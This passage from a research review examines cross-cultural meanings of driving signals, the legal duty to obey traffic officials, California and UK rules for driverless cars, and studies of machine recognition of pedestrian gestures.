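The controlled comparisons are narrower, but they show that a signal can carry different weight in two countries even when its official meaning is the same. Sheppard, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-cultural effects on drivers' use of explicit and implicit communicative cues*, compared British and Malaysian drivers. People in both countries drive on the left under similar rules, but Malaysia has far more motorcycles, and earlier research found that Malaysian motorcyclists indicate only about 40% of the times they should.

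The participants were 83 British and 100 Malaysian students, nearly all with five years of driving experience or less. They watched two-second videos of a car or motorcycle coming towards them near a junction. Each video stopped just before the vehicle would have started to turn, and participants had to predict whether it would turn or go straight on. The indicator was truthful in half of the 96 trials and misleading in the rest, where the vehicle either turned without indicating or indicated and went straight on. The researchers filmed half of the videos in each country so that neither group had an advantage.

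They measured accuracy with a score called d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of turning vehicles that a participant said would turn. The false-alarm rate is the share of vehicles going straight that the participant said would turn. The function z converts each share into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a normal curve. The score separates the ability to tell the vehicles apart from a tendency to answer "turn". A score of 0 means guessing, and higher scores are better.

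| Participants | Vehicle | Truthful indicator | Misleading indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| British | Car | 2.78 | 0.83 |
| British | Motorcycle | 2.65 | 0.41 |
| Malaysian | Car | 2.84 | 1.69 |
| Malaysian | Motorcycle | 2.08 | 1.89 |

As a rough guide, someone with no leaning towards either answer would be right about 58% of the time with a score of 0.41 and about 83% of the time with a score of 1.89. The British participants did well when the indicator was accurate, but did little better than chance when a motorcycle's indicator was misleading. Malaysians judged motorcycles almost equally well in both cases, so they must have relied mostly on other cues, perhaps how a motorcycle leans or how its rider looks into the side road.

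This doesn't make Malaysians better at predicting traffic because, as Sheppard and colleagues point out, the experiment made indicators useless overall, which penalised anyone who trusted them. Trusting indicators makes sense in Britain, where most drivers use them at junctions. Each group seems to have learned how far it could rely on indicators at home. The participants were mostly young women watching videos, so the difference might be larger or smaller among experienced drivers in real traffic.

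The result means that an agent needs to know what a signal stands for, how often people in a given place use it truthfully, and how often they leave it out. For example, a missing indicator is better evidence that a vehicle will go straight on in a city where nearly everyone indicates than in one where most motorcyclists don't.

The meanings of movements may vary less between countries than the meanings of signals do, at least where traffic is similar. Ehrhardt, Merat and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing implicit communication via longitudinal driving dynamics*, studied 27 British and 32 German drivers in simulators in Leeds and Karlsruhe. Participants joined a motorway from a slip road while another car drove alongside in the nearest lane. Later they passed a second slip road, where another car tried to join in front of or behind them. In each encounter the other car sped up, kept its speed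 or slowed down, and participants rated how cooperative and how critical its behaviour was.

When the other car was on the slip road, German and British participants both rated slowing down as the most cooperative and least critical behaviour. The groups differed more when participants were joining the motorway themselves. Germans rated a car on the motorway as most cooperative when it slowed down, while the British ratings showed no clear preference.

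The differences were clearer in what people did. German participants always let an accelerating car join ahead of them and always stayed ahead of a slowing one. But when the car on the slip road slowed down, about a third of the British participants braked so hard that it joined in front of them. A driverless car that slows to give way to a British driver may therefore need to check whether that driver goes ahead or also tries to give way.

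It is hard to know how much of this was cultural. The British slip road had two lanes, as is usual in Britain, and some participants tried to force their way across before seeing what the other car would do. The researchers used different simulators in the two countries and translated the questionnaires. They also analysed each country's ratings separately, so a significant result in only one doesn't prove that the countries differ. Ehrhardt and colleagues conclude that the differences are probably small enough for automated vehicles to cross the border without changing how they drive. That is reasonable for merging in these two countries, but the study provides little evidence about waves and flashes or about countries with very different traffic.

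The preferences participants stated afterwards also differed from their responses in the simulator. British drivers most often said they would like a car on the slip road to accelerate, although in the simulator they had rated slowing down as more cooperative. Dong and colleagues reported only the later answers, so they presented the British and Germans as wanting different things. A developer who relied on that summary would program a national difference that was mostly absent when people experienced the situation.

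Researchers have begun to compare more informal signals directly. The University of Leeds' *Gaps, risks, and unwritten rules of the road* describes a project on British and Malaysian drivers, including their use of headlight flashes. It ran from November 2024 to October 2026 and combined simulators with observations on real roads. Most research on communication between drivers comes from rich Western countries, and according to the project's description, it is not yet known whether the findings apply elsewhere.

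### Moving an agent to a new city

For each country, an agent would do better with several possible meanings for a signal, and an estimate of how common each one is, than with a single meaning. If "police ahead" were the only meaning recorded for a headlight flash in Australia, a driverless car would ignore every driver who flashed to let it turn. No single meaning would work in Japan, where two of the meanings of a flash are nearly opposite. The agent should have separate estimates for junctions, merges and open roads, and for different regions where customs vary.

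Even accurate local estimates can't show which custom a particular driver follows. As Haghani notes, drivers in Australia come from around the world and bring different "road languages". A number plate shows where the car is registered, which may not be where the driver learned to drive, and a tourist's hired car will have local plates. Guessing someone's origin from their face would be unreliable and unfair. In a city with many newcomers, an agent has to consider more than one meaning until the other vehicle's movement makes the driver's intention clearer.

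Either custom can be dangerous in a new city. In Fukuyama and Kita's model, a driver who learned that a flash means "go" will pull out and crash when a local driver flashes to mean "keep clear". A driver who learned that it means "keep clear" will only wait unnecessarily when a local driver flashes. But if the newcomer flashes as a warning and drives on, a local driver who takes the flash as an invitation will pull out, and the two will crash. A car that has just arrived should therefore avoid flashing as a warning. It should also be more reluctant to treat a flash as an invitation than a car whose makers have studied the local traffic. How much more reluctant depends on how bad a delay or a crash would be.

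The same problem affects any single model trained on traffic from many cities. If most of its examples come from places where drivers flash their headlights to let others go first, it may apply that meaning in a city where drivers flash to claim priority. More varied data can help only if the model learns how the meaning depends on location, because otherwise it may learn a mix of customs that no city follows.

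For example, Waymo (2026) says that local professionals drove its cars for tens of thousands of miles in London, which gave the system a baseline and let the company train it in a simulated version of the city. In April 2026 the cars began driving themselves there with trained specialists behind the wheel. Recordings of local drivers are useful because they can show both the signals drivers meet and how people who know the city respond to them.

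According to Koopman, in *How do you teach a robotaxi London?*, the company also trains its cars to recognise hand gestures and works with local police and emergency services months in advance. Waymo's chief product officer, Saswat Panigrahi, said that "flashing lights mean different things in different cities". He had just mentioned sirens, so he probably meant the lights on emergency vehicles rather than headlight flashes between ordinary drivers. Officials can explain their signals to a company before it launches, but no organisation can explain what every driver means by flashing their headlights at a junction.

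Waymo has also had to study London's zebra crossings. Eastern Eye reports that staff drove the cars manually for two months to familiarise the technology with the city, and that drivers and pedestrians at zebra crossings typically rely on subtle eye contact. AlAdawy and colleagues' photographs suggest that pedestrians can rarely see a driver's eyes while a car is still approaching, so the cars may have more to learn from how Londoners slow down and step out than from eye contact. Once a car has stopped, a pedestrian who looks for a nod from the driver won't get one, because the car has no driver.

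Flashes and waves are rare in ordinary traffic, so developers will probably need to search their local recordings for them and look at what each sender did next.

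## Whose signals must a driver or a driverless car obey?

Local custom shapes what a wave or a flash means, but the law determines whether anyone has to act on it, and laws on this differ much less between countries than customs do. A police officer directing traffic overrides lights, signs and the ordinary rules of priority, but nobody is legally required to obey a signal from another road user.

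### Officials come first

The most widely shared version of this ranking is in the United Nations' *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), better known as the Vienna Convention. Article 6 requires road users to promptly obey authorised officials directing traffic, whose instructions take precedence over signs, traffic lights, road markings and traffic regulations. A driver should therefore go through a red light if an officer beckons, and stop at a green light if the officer raises a hand. Article 5 puts traffic lights above priority signs, and puts lights, signs and markings above the general rules.

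Article 6 also recommends that countries write certain gestures into their laws. An arm raised upright means that everyone must stop, except drivers who can no longer stop safely and drivers already in an intersection. Arms stretched out sideways mean that traffic in front of and behind the official must stop, and the official may then lower them without ending the order.

The treaty binds governments, not drivers. Countries that join must make their road rules match it in substance, but they need not set penalties for breaking those rules. The United Nations lists 91 parties, including Romania and Britain, though Britain ratified it only in 2018. The United States, Japan and Australia are not parties and rely on their own laws.

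In Britain, rule 105 of The Highway Code requires drivers to obey signals from police officers, traffic officers and traffic wardens. Traffic officers can stop vehicles on most motorways and some A-roads in England and Wales, but not on other roads. The rule also covers the signs that school crossing patrols use, but does not mention their gestures.

American states have their own lists of people whose signals drivers must obey. California's is spread over several sections of its Vehicle Code and includes flaggers, who control traffic around roadworks.

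| Who gives the direction | When a driver in California must follow it |
|---|---|
| Police officer | The officer is in uniform and carrying out duties under the Vehicle Code |
| Firefighter, paid or volunteer | The firefighter wears a badge or insignia and is protecting the crew and its equipment |
| Flagger | The flagger works for the road authority or its contractor and is controlling traffic through or around the work |
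| School crossing guard | The guard is not a student, wears the official insignia and is protecting someone crossing near a school |
| Person appointed by a city or county to regulate traffic | The person wears insignia issued by that authority and is doing the appointed job |
| Any other driver or pedestrian | Never |

Each of these powers depends on what the person is doing at the time, and most also depend on what the person is wearing. An off-duty crossing guard has no more authority to direct a car than anyone else.

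Other road users can still give up their own priority. Under the Vienna Convention's definition of giving way, a driver who must give way may not move if this might force other drivers to change speed or direction abruptly. When an oncoming driver has already stopped to wait, turning in front of her doesn't force her to do either. But if the turn would make a cyclist beside her brake abruptly, the turning driver must still wait.

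### The status of rules 110 and 111

The British rules on flashing headlights carry less legal weight than the duty to obey a police officer. According to The Highway Code's *Introduction*, rules with the word "MUST" are legal requirements, and breaking one is a criminal offence. Rules 110 and 111 don't contain the word, so a driver who flashes to let someone out does not commit an offence merely by ignoring rule 110.

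Courts can still use advisory rules as evidence when they decide who was liable. After a collision, a lawyer could cite rule 110 against the driver who flashed their headlights to say something other than "I am here", or rule 111 against the driver who took the flash as an invitation to proceed.

Rule 111 allows the second driver to move, with the advice "Use your own judgement and proceed carefully." Similarly, under Rule 104, drivers who see any signal should proceed only when they are satisfied that it is safe. A driverless car could therefore move after a flash and still follow the Code, provided it had checked for itself that the way was clear.

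A headlight flash can also be part of a binding order. Under rule 106, police who want to stop a vehicle may attract the driver's attention by flashing their headlights, usually from behind, and the driver must then pull over as soon as it is safe. Software that ignored every headlight flash could miss the start of a police stop.

### When a courtesy signal ends in court

Courts have little sympathy for drivers who excuse bad driving by saying that someone flashed their headlights. In Romania, a driver who lost his licence for failing to yield challenged the penalty on the grounds that an oncoming driver had flashed at him. According to Daily Driven's *Gentleman's agreement driving brought to court* (2025), he took the flash as an offer of priority, drove on and met the other car in the middle of the intersection.

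The judge held that a headlight flash isn't a legally valid way to grant priority. Romania's traffic regulations give it no universal meaning, and drivers use it for several purposes, including insisting on their own priority. By this reasoning, the excuse fails even if the oncoming driver did mean to wait. The judge ruled on the driver who moved and did not decide whether the driver who flashed was also at fault.

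The English court that dealt with the York collision was similarly strict, and gave Florin Varga a fine and a driving ban.

Claims for compensation produce more varied results, because a court can divide the blame. In *Clarke v Winchurch* (1969), a bus driver flashed the headlights to let a car pull out, and a moped overtaking the bus hit the car. The Court of Appeal held that neither the car driver nor the bus driver was negligent. The car driver had pulled out very slowly, and the flash meant only that he could come out as far as the bus was concerned.

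*Clarke v Winchurch* does not protect every driver who edges out slowly. In *Worsfold v Howe* (1980), a motorist crept out past stationary traffic and a motorcyclist hit him. The Court of Appeal held them equally to blame and explained that *Clarke* had been decided on its own facts and laid down no general rule.

American courts disagree about whether a driver who signals another to go owes a duty to anyone the other driver then hits. In *Gilmer v. Ellington* (2008), a California appeal court held that a driver who stopped to let another turn across his path owed no duty to a motorcyclist hit by the turning car. In *Key v. Hamilton* (2012), the Indiana Court of Appeals upheld a verdict against a truck driver who had waved another motorist on, holding that he owed a duty to the person that motorist collided with.

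The disagreement is partly about whether a wave means only "I will wait" or also "The road is clear". On either view, the turning driver still has a duty to look.

The maker of a driverless car should not expect a stranger's wave to work as a defence. A recording might prove that the oncoming driver flashed, but under the Romanian judge's reasoning the flash would not have given the car priority. Moving slowly enough to stop for a hidden moped would make the collision less likely and, in England, would help the maker's case.

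The American cases are also relevant to cars that send signals. Suppose a driverless car stops and displays "Go ahead" to a pedestrian, who then steps into the path of a car in the next lane. A court that followed Indiana's approach might hold the driverless car's maker partly responsible. A display that read "Waiting" would give the pedestrian less assurance that it was safe to cross.

Some fraudsters flash their headlights to offer to wait, then exploit the weak legal position of drivers who rely on the signal. Titi Aur, a Romanian former rally driver and expert in defensive driving, describes gangs who did this in cars that were already damaged. They claimed compensation or threatened to call the police unless the victim paid on the spot. Victims had reason to fear the police because they had broken the priority rules.

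### What California requires of driverless cars

The laws about obeying officials were written for human drivers. The Vienna Convention originally required every moving vehicle to have a driver. A later amendment, Article 34 bis, allows an automated driving system to satisfy that requirement if it complies with national law. Each country or state therefore has to work out how a driverless car should obey a police officer.

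California has some of the most detailed rules. In April 2026 its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new regulations, including *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*. Before a company can put driverless cars into commercial service, it must certify that their automated driving system is designed to comply with all the Vehicle Code's provisions on driving, which include the duties towards officers, flaggers and crossing guards.

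An exception allows breaking a rule when that is necessary to enhance the safety of the occupants or other road users. It should allow a car to stay where it is when an officer beckons it forward without noticing a child in the way.

The certificate concerns how the company designed the system, so one missed hand signal would not prove it false. The California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* similarly requires companies applying to test without a driver to certify that the system is designed to detect and respond to first responders, as far as the Vehicle Code requires.

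Since 1 July 2026, section 38751 of the Vehicle Code, which FindLaw reproduces, has also required a company running cars without a human operator inside to staff an emergency telephone line for officials and answer calls within 30 seconds. Each car needs a two-way voice device that connects a nearby official to a remote operator, also within 30 seconds. The operator must be able to immobilise the car, let the official move it, or make it move as the official directs.

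Slow responses had been a problem. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, one emergency call to Waymo was on hold for 53 minutes, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

The voice link lets an officer explain a gesture that a car has failed to interpret. It helps most when the car has already stopped. A car at 30 mph covers about 400 metres in 30 seconds, so it still has to recognise a raised hand on its own.

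Emergency officials can also tell a company to keep its cars out of an area, and the company must instruct its fleet within two minutes. An agency that wants to send these messages first notifies the company, which then has 30 business days to provide the information needed to set up the system. That gives the two sides time to agree on how the company will recognise a genuine message, an arrangement that a car doesn't have with a stranger standing in the road.

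These powers belong to an "emergency response official", a term that includes dispatchers, police officers, firefighters and emergency medical staff. The definition is open-ended, but it does not name flaggers or school crossing guards. A flagger can lawfully order a car to stop, but may have no right to use the voice link if the car does not stop.

The rules for driverless lorries are broader in one respect. When a lorry has to detour, its remote staff must follow directions from first responders and from "traffic control personnel", which presumably includes flaggers. During a traffic stop or an inspection, they must not move the lorry unless a law enforcement officer directs them to.

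Enforcement is weaker than it would be for a human driver. Since 1 July 2026, officers who see a driverless car break a traffic law have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer marks it for priority review because the car seemed to endanger people.

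According to the State Assembly's paper, a notice carries no set penalty, and it is unclear what the DMV will do with one. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code*, a notice creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the company can dispute the notice. But the DMV can restrict a company's fleet size, area or hours, or suspend its permit. Notices could give it evidence for doing so, especially if several officers report the same fault.

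### What Britain requires

British law is less settled. The Road Traffic Act 1988 places the duty to stop for a uniformed police officer on the person driving, which leaves a gap when nobody is driving. Part 3 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 addresses this. Section 57 covers how stopping powers apply to automated vehicles, and section 58 covers seizing and detaining them.

These sections are probably not yet in force, because ministers have been bringing the Act into effect in stages. Sections 55 and 56, on tampering and vehicle parts, took effect in January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*. Most of Part 5, which sets up permits for automated passenger services, followed in May. Neither step included the stopping powers, and the government now plans for the Act to be fully in operation in late 2027 instead of 2026.

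For now, a test car with a trained specialist behind the wheel raises few new questions, because the specialist can take over when an officer signals. A car with nobody in the driver's seat is a harder case.

Under the Act, a person sitting in a self-driving car will generally not be liable for how it drives while the system is in control. Regulators will instead be able to issue compliance notices and financial penalties to the companies responsible. If regulators treat repeated failures to stop for officers as a breach of a company's obligations, Britain will have a clearer penalty than a California notice provides.

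### People who direct traffic without clear authority

Suppose two cars have collided just beyond a blind bend at night, and the police have not arrived. A motorist who stopped to help puts on a reflective vest, walks back up the road and signals to approaching traffic with a torch. She isn't an official, so nobody has to obey her, but a driverless car that reaches her must still either follow her signals or ignore them.

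The best reason to follow her signals is that she has seen the crash. She may know that someone is lying in the road or that fuel has spilled across it, which the car's sensors can't detect around the bend. The car may hit the casualty if it drives past her, or block the ambulance if it stops and ignores every direction to move on.

Road law also calls for ordinary people to give some warnings. Article 7 of the Vienna Convention recommends requiring road users to warn others of any obstruction they cause and can't remove immediately. It also requires all road users to avoid behaviour likely to endanger people. A driver who ignored the woman's torch and hit someone could be at fault for disregarding good evidence of danger, even though she had no authority to stop him.

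The main reason for caution is that anyone can buy a reflective vest. Cyclists, delivery workers and car park attendants wear them, and so could someone who wanted to trap a car with a passenger inside. Activists have already immobilised driverless cars, in 2023, by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, according to the State Assembly's paper. If a vest and a raised hand could control one car, the same trick would probably work on every car with the same software.

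An honest volunteer can also be wrong. The woman at the bend may wave a car into the opposite lane to get round the wreck, believing that another helper is holding back the oncoming traffic. If that helper has wandered off, the car will meet a vehicle coming the other way.

The car has a much stronger reason to follow a volunteer's signal to stop than her signal to go. Stopping seldom requires the car to break a rule, and a false alarm usually causes only a delay, although it might leave a passenger in an unsafe place. Moving into the opposite lane or through a red light could cause a serious crash, and a volunteer, unlike an officer, cannot override the light. California's safety exception might sometimes justify crossing a line to get around a wreck, but only because of the hazard, since her wave gives the car no permission.

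A construction worker away from the marked site may have authority to direct traffic at one moment and lack it the next. California's rule covers traffic "through or around" the affected area while the work is going on. A worker who walks a short way beyond the cones to hold back cars for a reversing lorry is probably still within the rule. If he crosses the street to buy lunch and waves at a friend, he is not directing traffic. He wears the same vest in both cases, so the car has to consider what he is doing and what is happening around him.

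The law's tests of identity are difficult to apply from a moving car. The Vienna Convention requires officials directing traffic to be easy to identify at a distance, day and night. California requires official insignia for crossing guards and for people whom a city appoints to regulate traffic, so bright clothing isn't enough. But a driver has to start braking fifty metres away, where a badge may be invisible. Even a volunteer at a street fair may have the city's insignia, in which case her directions are binding.

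The voice device that California requires for officials could help with these cases if companies also answered other people who used it. A remote operator could ask the woman at the bend what had happened, whether anyone was hurt, and who was holding back the traffic on the other side.

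## How well can machines read human gestures?

Software can locate a person's joints in an image and recognize a clear, deliberate gesture made close to the camera. It has done much worse on video of real streets, where gestures tend to be small and quick and most arm movements aren't signals. There is little evidence on whether it can identify whom a gesture is for. Most published tests used models from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

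### From camera to meaning

A driverless car that detects someone with a raised hand has to work out the position of their limbs, follow the movement and match it to a meaning. It then has to decide whether the person is signaling to it, and whether they are an official whose directions it must follow.

Detection software usually draws a box around each person, which shows where they are but not whether they are sitting, standing or waving. In 2022, Waymo's *Utilizing key point and pose estimation for the task of autonomous driving* described how the company's cars also estimate *key points*, which are positions on the body, mostly at joints. Engineers call this *pose estimation*. The cars use cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, to place the points in three dimensions.

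According to Waymo, a person's head often points where they plan to go, and their body points the way they are already heading. Key points also help when only an arm or a leg is visible, as when someone steps out of a parked car. Waymo's cars could already detect some gestures without key points. The company wanted to detect them earlier and more accurately, but it gave no error rates.

Mahdi, Rezaei and Merat (2026), in *Gesture Matters*, explain one way to get from key points to a gesture. They used 180 short videos of pedestrians who were signalling or standing still. Software marked 17 key points on the pedestrian in every frame. Someone near the camera looks larger than someone further away, so the researchers rescaled each point:

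p̂ = (p − c) / s

Here p is the position of the key point, c is the midpoint between the hips, and s is the size of the torso, measured as the average distance between each shoulder and each hip. The torso was chosen because its size changes little when people gesture.

They then reduced each video to 76 numbers. Of these, 71 described the pose, for example the average position of each key point and the distance between the hands. The other five described the hands' speed and how it changed. A random forest, a program that combines the votes of many simple decision trees, used these numbers to classify each video as "stop", "go", "thanks or greeting" or "no gesture".

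The program was right 83% of the time using pose alone, 67% using movement alone and 87% using both. Adding movement raised its success on "stop" gestures from 59% to 71%. Movement helps because a hand raised in greeting is more likely to wave than one raised to stop a car. Some of the program's remaining errors on "stop" gestures occurred because some people move their arms repeatedly when they want a car to stop.

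The conditions were also easier than in real traffic. Each video showed one pedestrian from the front, cropped from the scene, and the researchers removed the frames before and after the gesture. A car would have to find the pedestrian and the start of the gesture by itself. The researchers also left out gestures that didn't fit their definitions, such as waving an arm from side to side to mean "stop it". The percentages match a test set of only 54 videos, so adding movement to pose would have corrected just two more answers.

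### Vision-language models and acted gestures

A program that sorts gestures into four categories can't recognise a fifth kind. *Enhancing Visual-Language Models in Zero-Shot Pedestrian Navigation Gesture Recognition* (Bossen, 2025), a master's thesis from Aalborg University, describes a video in which a bus driver puts out a hand to warn a cyclist about a pedestrian the cyclist can't see. The movement doesn't look like a standard "stop", but the cyclist understands it and stops. A *vision-language model*, which takes images or video together with text and answers in text, might interpret such a gesture without being trained specifically on it, because it has learned from a wide range of pictures and descriptions.

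Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer (2025), in *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?*, tested this idea on three models that could run on a single graphics card. They filmed one actor indoors against a white wall, one to two metres from the camera. The eight clips lasted one to four seconds and included gestures for "reverse", "follow" and "hail" (as in hailing a taxi). They mostly showed the models eight frames at a time, about a quarter of a second of video.

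In the first test, the models described each segment in words. The researchers converted the descriptions into lists of numbers representing their meaning and measured how similar they were to a reference description. Two rewordings of the same sentence scored about 0.80. The models' descriptions averaged between 0.44 and 0.50, but those by licensed drivers averaged only 0.54. The measure is therefore a poor guide to how far the models fall short of people.

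The second test was clearer. The models had to choose one of nine labels for each of 62 segments, and the researchers sorted the drivers' descriptions into the same labels for comparison. Random guessing would be right about 11% of the time. The table also gives the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines two measures. Precision is the share of a model's reports of a gesture that are right, and recall is the share of that gesture's real occurrences that the model finds:

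F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Source of the answers | Model published | Accuracy | F1 | Typical mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers' descriptions | – | 72% | 0.70 | Similar gestures, such as "forward" and "follow", were hard to separate |
| VideoLLaMA3 | January 2025 | 52% | 0.39 | Took "reverse" for "stop" and "left" for "forward" |
| Qwen2 | September 2024 | 33% | 0.17 | Answered "stop" for 56 of the 62 segments |
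| VideoLLaMA2 | June 2024 | 15% | 0.14 | Answered "hail" for 53 of the 62 segments |

Qwen2 answered "stop" almost every time, so its 33% score probably reflects how many of the segments really were "stop". A quarter of a second is often too short for anyone to recognise a gesture. One of the drivers thought a segment of the "reverse" clip looked like a signal to stop or slow down, even though the drivers had the unfair advantage of knowing the whole video and its title.

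In the third test, someone read the descriptions aloud to a participant, who acted them out. The researchers then measured the average squared distance between matching key points in the participant's pose and the original actor's. For the "reverse" clip, the error was about 300 with the reference description, about 400 with those from the two VideoLLaMA models and about 600 with Qwen2's. The participant and the actor were different heights, which could also have raised the error, and a movement made slightly too early counted as wrong.

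For his thesis, Bossen filmed 118 more clips in an empty part of a car park, with one person standing 1 to 20 metres from the camera. He tested only VideoLLaMA3, the best of the three models, and this time showed it whole clips. It named 4% of the gestures correctly, while a program that always answered "stop" would have scored 22%. Drawing the person's skeleton onto the video raised the model's score to 7%, and adding a written description of the body's position raised it to 9% or 10%.

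The fall from 52% to 4% could have several causes, because the clips, the distances and the list of labels all changed. Distance can't explain all of it, since the model also did poorly on close clips. Distance does make pose estimation harder, though. Bossen calculated that a car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 16 metres to react and stop, but the small pose-estimation program he tried misplaced a waving arm at 15 metres and failed to detect the person beyond that. A robotaxi with lidar and better cameras should see further.

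### Recognising a gesture without knowing what to do

Some models name gestures well but still choose the wrong response. *SafeGesture* (Kim, Afroogh and Jiao, 2026) combined 600 photographs of six hand gestures with eight written scenarios, such as a lane with moving traffic, a hospital ward and a living room. Models had to name the gesture and then choose one of five responses: stop at once, slow down or pay more attention, get help, do nothing, or check because the evidence is insufficient. The right response depended on the scenario. For example, a model shown a raised palm should stop at once on a busy road but do nothing at home.

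GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, named 98.4% of the gestures correctly but chose the right response only 53.3% of the time. On the busy road it was right 47.7% of the time. When the researchers gave it the name of the gesture instead of a photograph, its overall score rose only to 56.2%. Always giving the most common right answer for each scenario, regardless of the gesture, would have scored 58.3%.

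When GPT-4o recognised a gesture but chose the wrong response, it usually did too little. It failed to intervene when it should have in 20.4% of all cases and intervened unnecessarily in 2.9%. The four smaller models almost never admitted uncertainty, which an agent that meets ambiguous signals every day needs to be able to do. "Check" was the right answer in a quarter of cases, but three of them never chose it and the fourth chose it 16 times in 4,800.

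The scores depend on what the researchers considered the right response. For example, they decided that a thumbs-up from someone in a traffic lane should make a machine slow down or pay more attention, and a careful driver might disagree. The 4,800 cases rest on only 48 such decisions, one for each pairing of gesture and scenario. Kim and colleagues also didn't test how well people would do. Even so, the comparison between naming gestures and responding to them shows that a high recognition score is a poor guide to what a model would do.

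### Why acted clips overstate performance in traffic

People who act out gestures for a camera usually make them large and clear. In real traffic, GPT-4o missed most gestures. *Understanding Pedestrian Gesture Misrecognition* (Tran, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used a public collection of 346 clips of pedestrians meeting vehicles, of which only 23 (about 7%) contained a gesture directed at the vehicle.

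In January 2025 the researchers showed GPT-4o these 23 clips, another 23 in which pedestrians looked at the vehicle without gesturing, and 23 in which they did neither. They worded the question about each clip in three ways and used the majority answer. The model missed the gesture or was unsure about it in 21 of the 23 clips that had one.

In 16 of those 21 clips, the gesture was subtle and quick. Some people raised a hand only to waist or chest height, where it blended in with their clothes, and others were holding shopping bags. One clip supposedly contained a nod that a researcher couldn't find even after watching it repeatedly. But the model also had trouble with five clearer gestures, including a hand raised above the shoulder.

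The model was also wrong or, more often, unsure about 26 of the 46 clips without gestures. Four of these showed people doing something unrelated, such as holding a phone or adjusting a hat. In the rest, the pedestrian had only looked at the vehicle or was already crossing. Tran and colleagues wanted to learn why the model made mistakes, not how often it would make them in traffic. Still, these results are far below GPT-4o's 98.4% on posed photographs.

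Acted clips also contain too many gestures. Nearly three-quarters of the videos that Mahdi and colleagues used showed someone signalling, and the people in the others hardly moved. A program tested on them therefore has little chance to mistake an ordinary movement for a signal.

Suppose a program caught 87% of the gestures in the full collection of 346 street clips and wrongly reported a gesture in 5% of the other clips. It would report about 20 real gestures and 16 false ones, so about 44% of its reports would be wrong. The problem grows in busy places, where a car may pass hundreds of pedestrians at one junction. A car that braked for every report would often stop for people scratching their heads, but if it required stronger evidence, it would miss more of the small gestures that people actually make.

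### Whom is the gesture for?

The tests so far mainly show two kinds of error. GPT-4o missed gestures in the street clips, and VideoLLaMA2 mistook the "reverse" gesture for "stop". A machine can also name a gesture correctly but be wrong about who it is for. An officer may hold up one hand to stop a driverless car while beckoning the cross traffic with the other. If the car recognises the beckoning but treats it as meant for itself, it will drive into the cross traffic.

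Two of the eight acted clips by Bossen and colleagues show this kind of double signal, but the researchers scored only the part directed at the camera. They did not count how often a model confused the two addressees.

The position of the person's head and body is an obvious clue. GPT-4o's explanations of the street clips often mentioned whether the pedestrian was facing the vehicle, how close they were and whether they were walking into its path. These clues also misled the model in 24 of the clips without gestures, leading it to suggest that the pedestrian might be communicating with the vehicle. People look at approaching cars for their own safety, so a face turned towards the car is only weak evidence that the person is communicating with it.

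The available recordings don't help much with training. The people who labelled clips for Bossen's thesis skipped gestures meant for anyone other than the driver of the filming car, so a program trained on those labels would have no labelled examples of such gestures. Bossen suggests adding a yes-or-no label for whether each gesture is meant for the car.

Sound might also help. Greer, Fleig and colleagues (2026), in *Looking and Listening Inside and Outside*, propose adding microphones so that cars can use shouts and traffic directors' whistles to interpret gestures. If a traffic director is looking at the car when blowing the whistle, the next gesture is more likely to be meant for that car, though the whistle alone doesn't identify a particular driver. Traffic noise could make such sounds hard to pick out.

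Two people may also direct the same car in different ways. The thesis was originally about this problem. Bossen recorded 38 staged clips to study it, each lasting 12 to 56 seconds. In one, a man playing a police officer and a civilian direct the car in opposite directions. Bossen never tested a model on these clips, because the models he had tried couldn't reliably recognise even a single gesture.

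The driver in the recording obeyed the officer rather than the civilians, explaining that the civilian was smiling and so didn't seem serious. Bossen had thought the driver might assume the civilians knew something the officer didn't, and obey them instead. The driver's judgement relied on a facial expression, which the pose-estimation software in the thesis often couldn't capture. The software found the person's body in 86% of frames, but the details of the face in only 35% and each hand in fewer than half.

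Bossen planned to recognise officials by their clothing, sorting people into police officers, firefighters, people in safety vests and civilians. He noted, however, that someone in a vest may have no authority.

### Newer models and cars on the road

Researchers have tested more recent models on broader traffic understanding, though these tests did not focus on gestures. In *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving*, Manalu, Hoang and colleagues (2026) showed 25 models 1,709 dashcam clips of collisions and other unusual events. GPT-5 did best, correctly explaining what was happening in 46.5% of clips. When the researchers asked it only to describe the scene, and did not mention danger, it identified the event in 31%.

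GPT-5 flagged 98% of the clips as showing something unusual or dangerous, but every clip contained such an event, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. Models trained specifically on driving showed no consistent advantage over general ones.

The standard test used 16 frames from each clip, and the clips averaged 7.7 seconds, so the models received about two frames per second. That is enough to follow a skidding lorry, but a quick wave could fall between two frames. A vision-language model will need more frames per second to read gestures, which takes more computing time while the car is moving.

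Gemini-3-Pro scored 72.4% on *OmniTraffic* (2026), a test of reasoning about traffic scenes. This was the best score among 11 models, but people without special expertise scored 92.9%. The models had the most trouble with questions about how junctions are laid out and how traffic changes over time. A self-driving car needs to understand both to work out which lane an officer is beckoning.

A car's own driving software may perform differently from a general-purpose model, but outsiders know little about it. Bossen's thesis describes amateur tests of version 12 of Tesla's driving software. In one video, a Tesla stopped for a pedestrian and drove on after she pointed to a parked car to show she wasn't crossing. Tesla said the car had taken her gesture into account. People from two YouTube channels then walked up to the road with and without gesturing, and found no difference in how the car behaved.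 The car may have been responding to where people were and how they moved.

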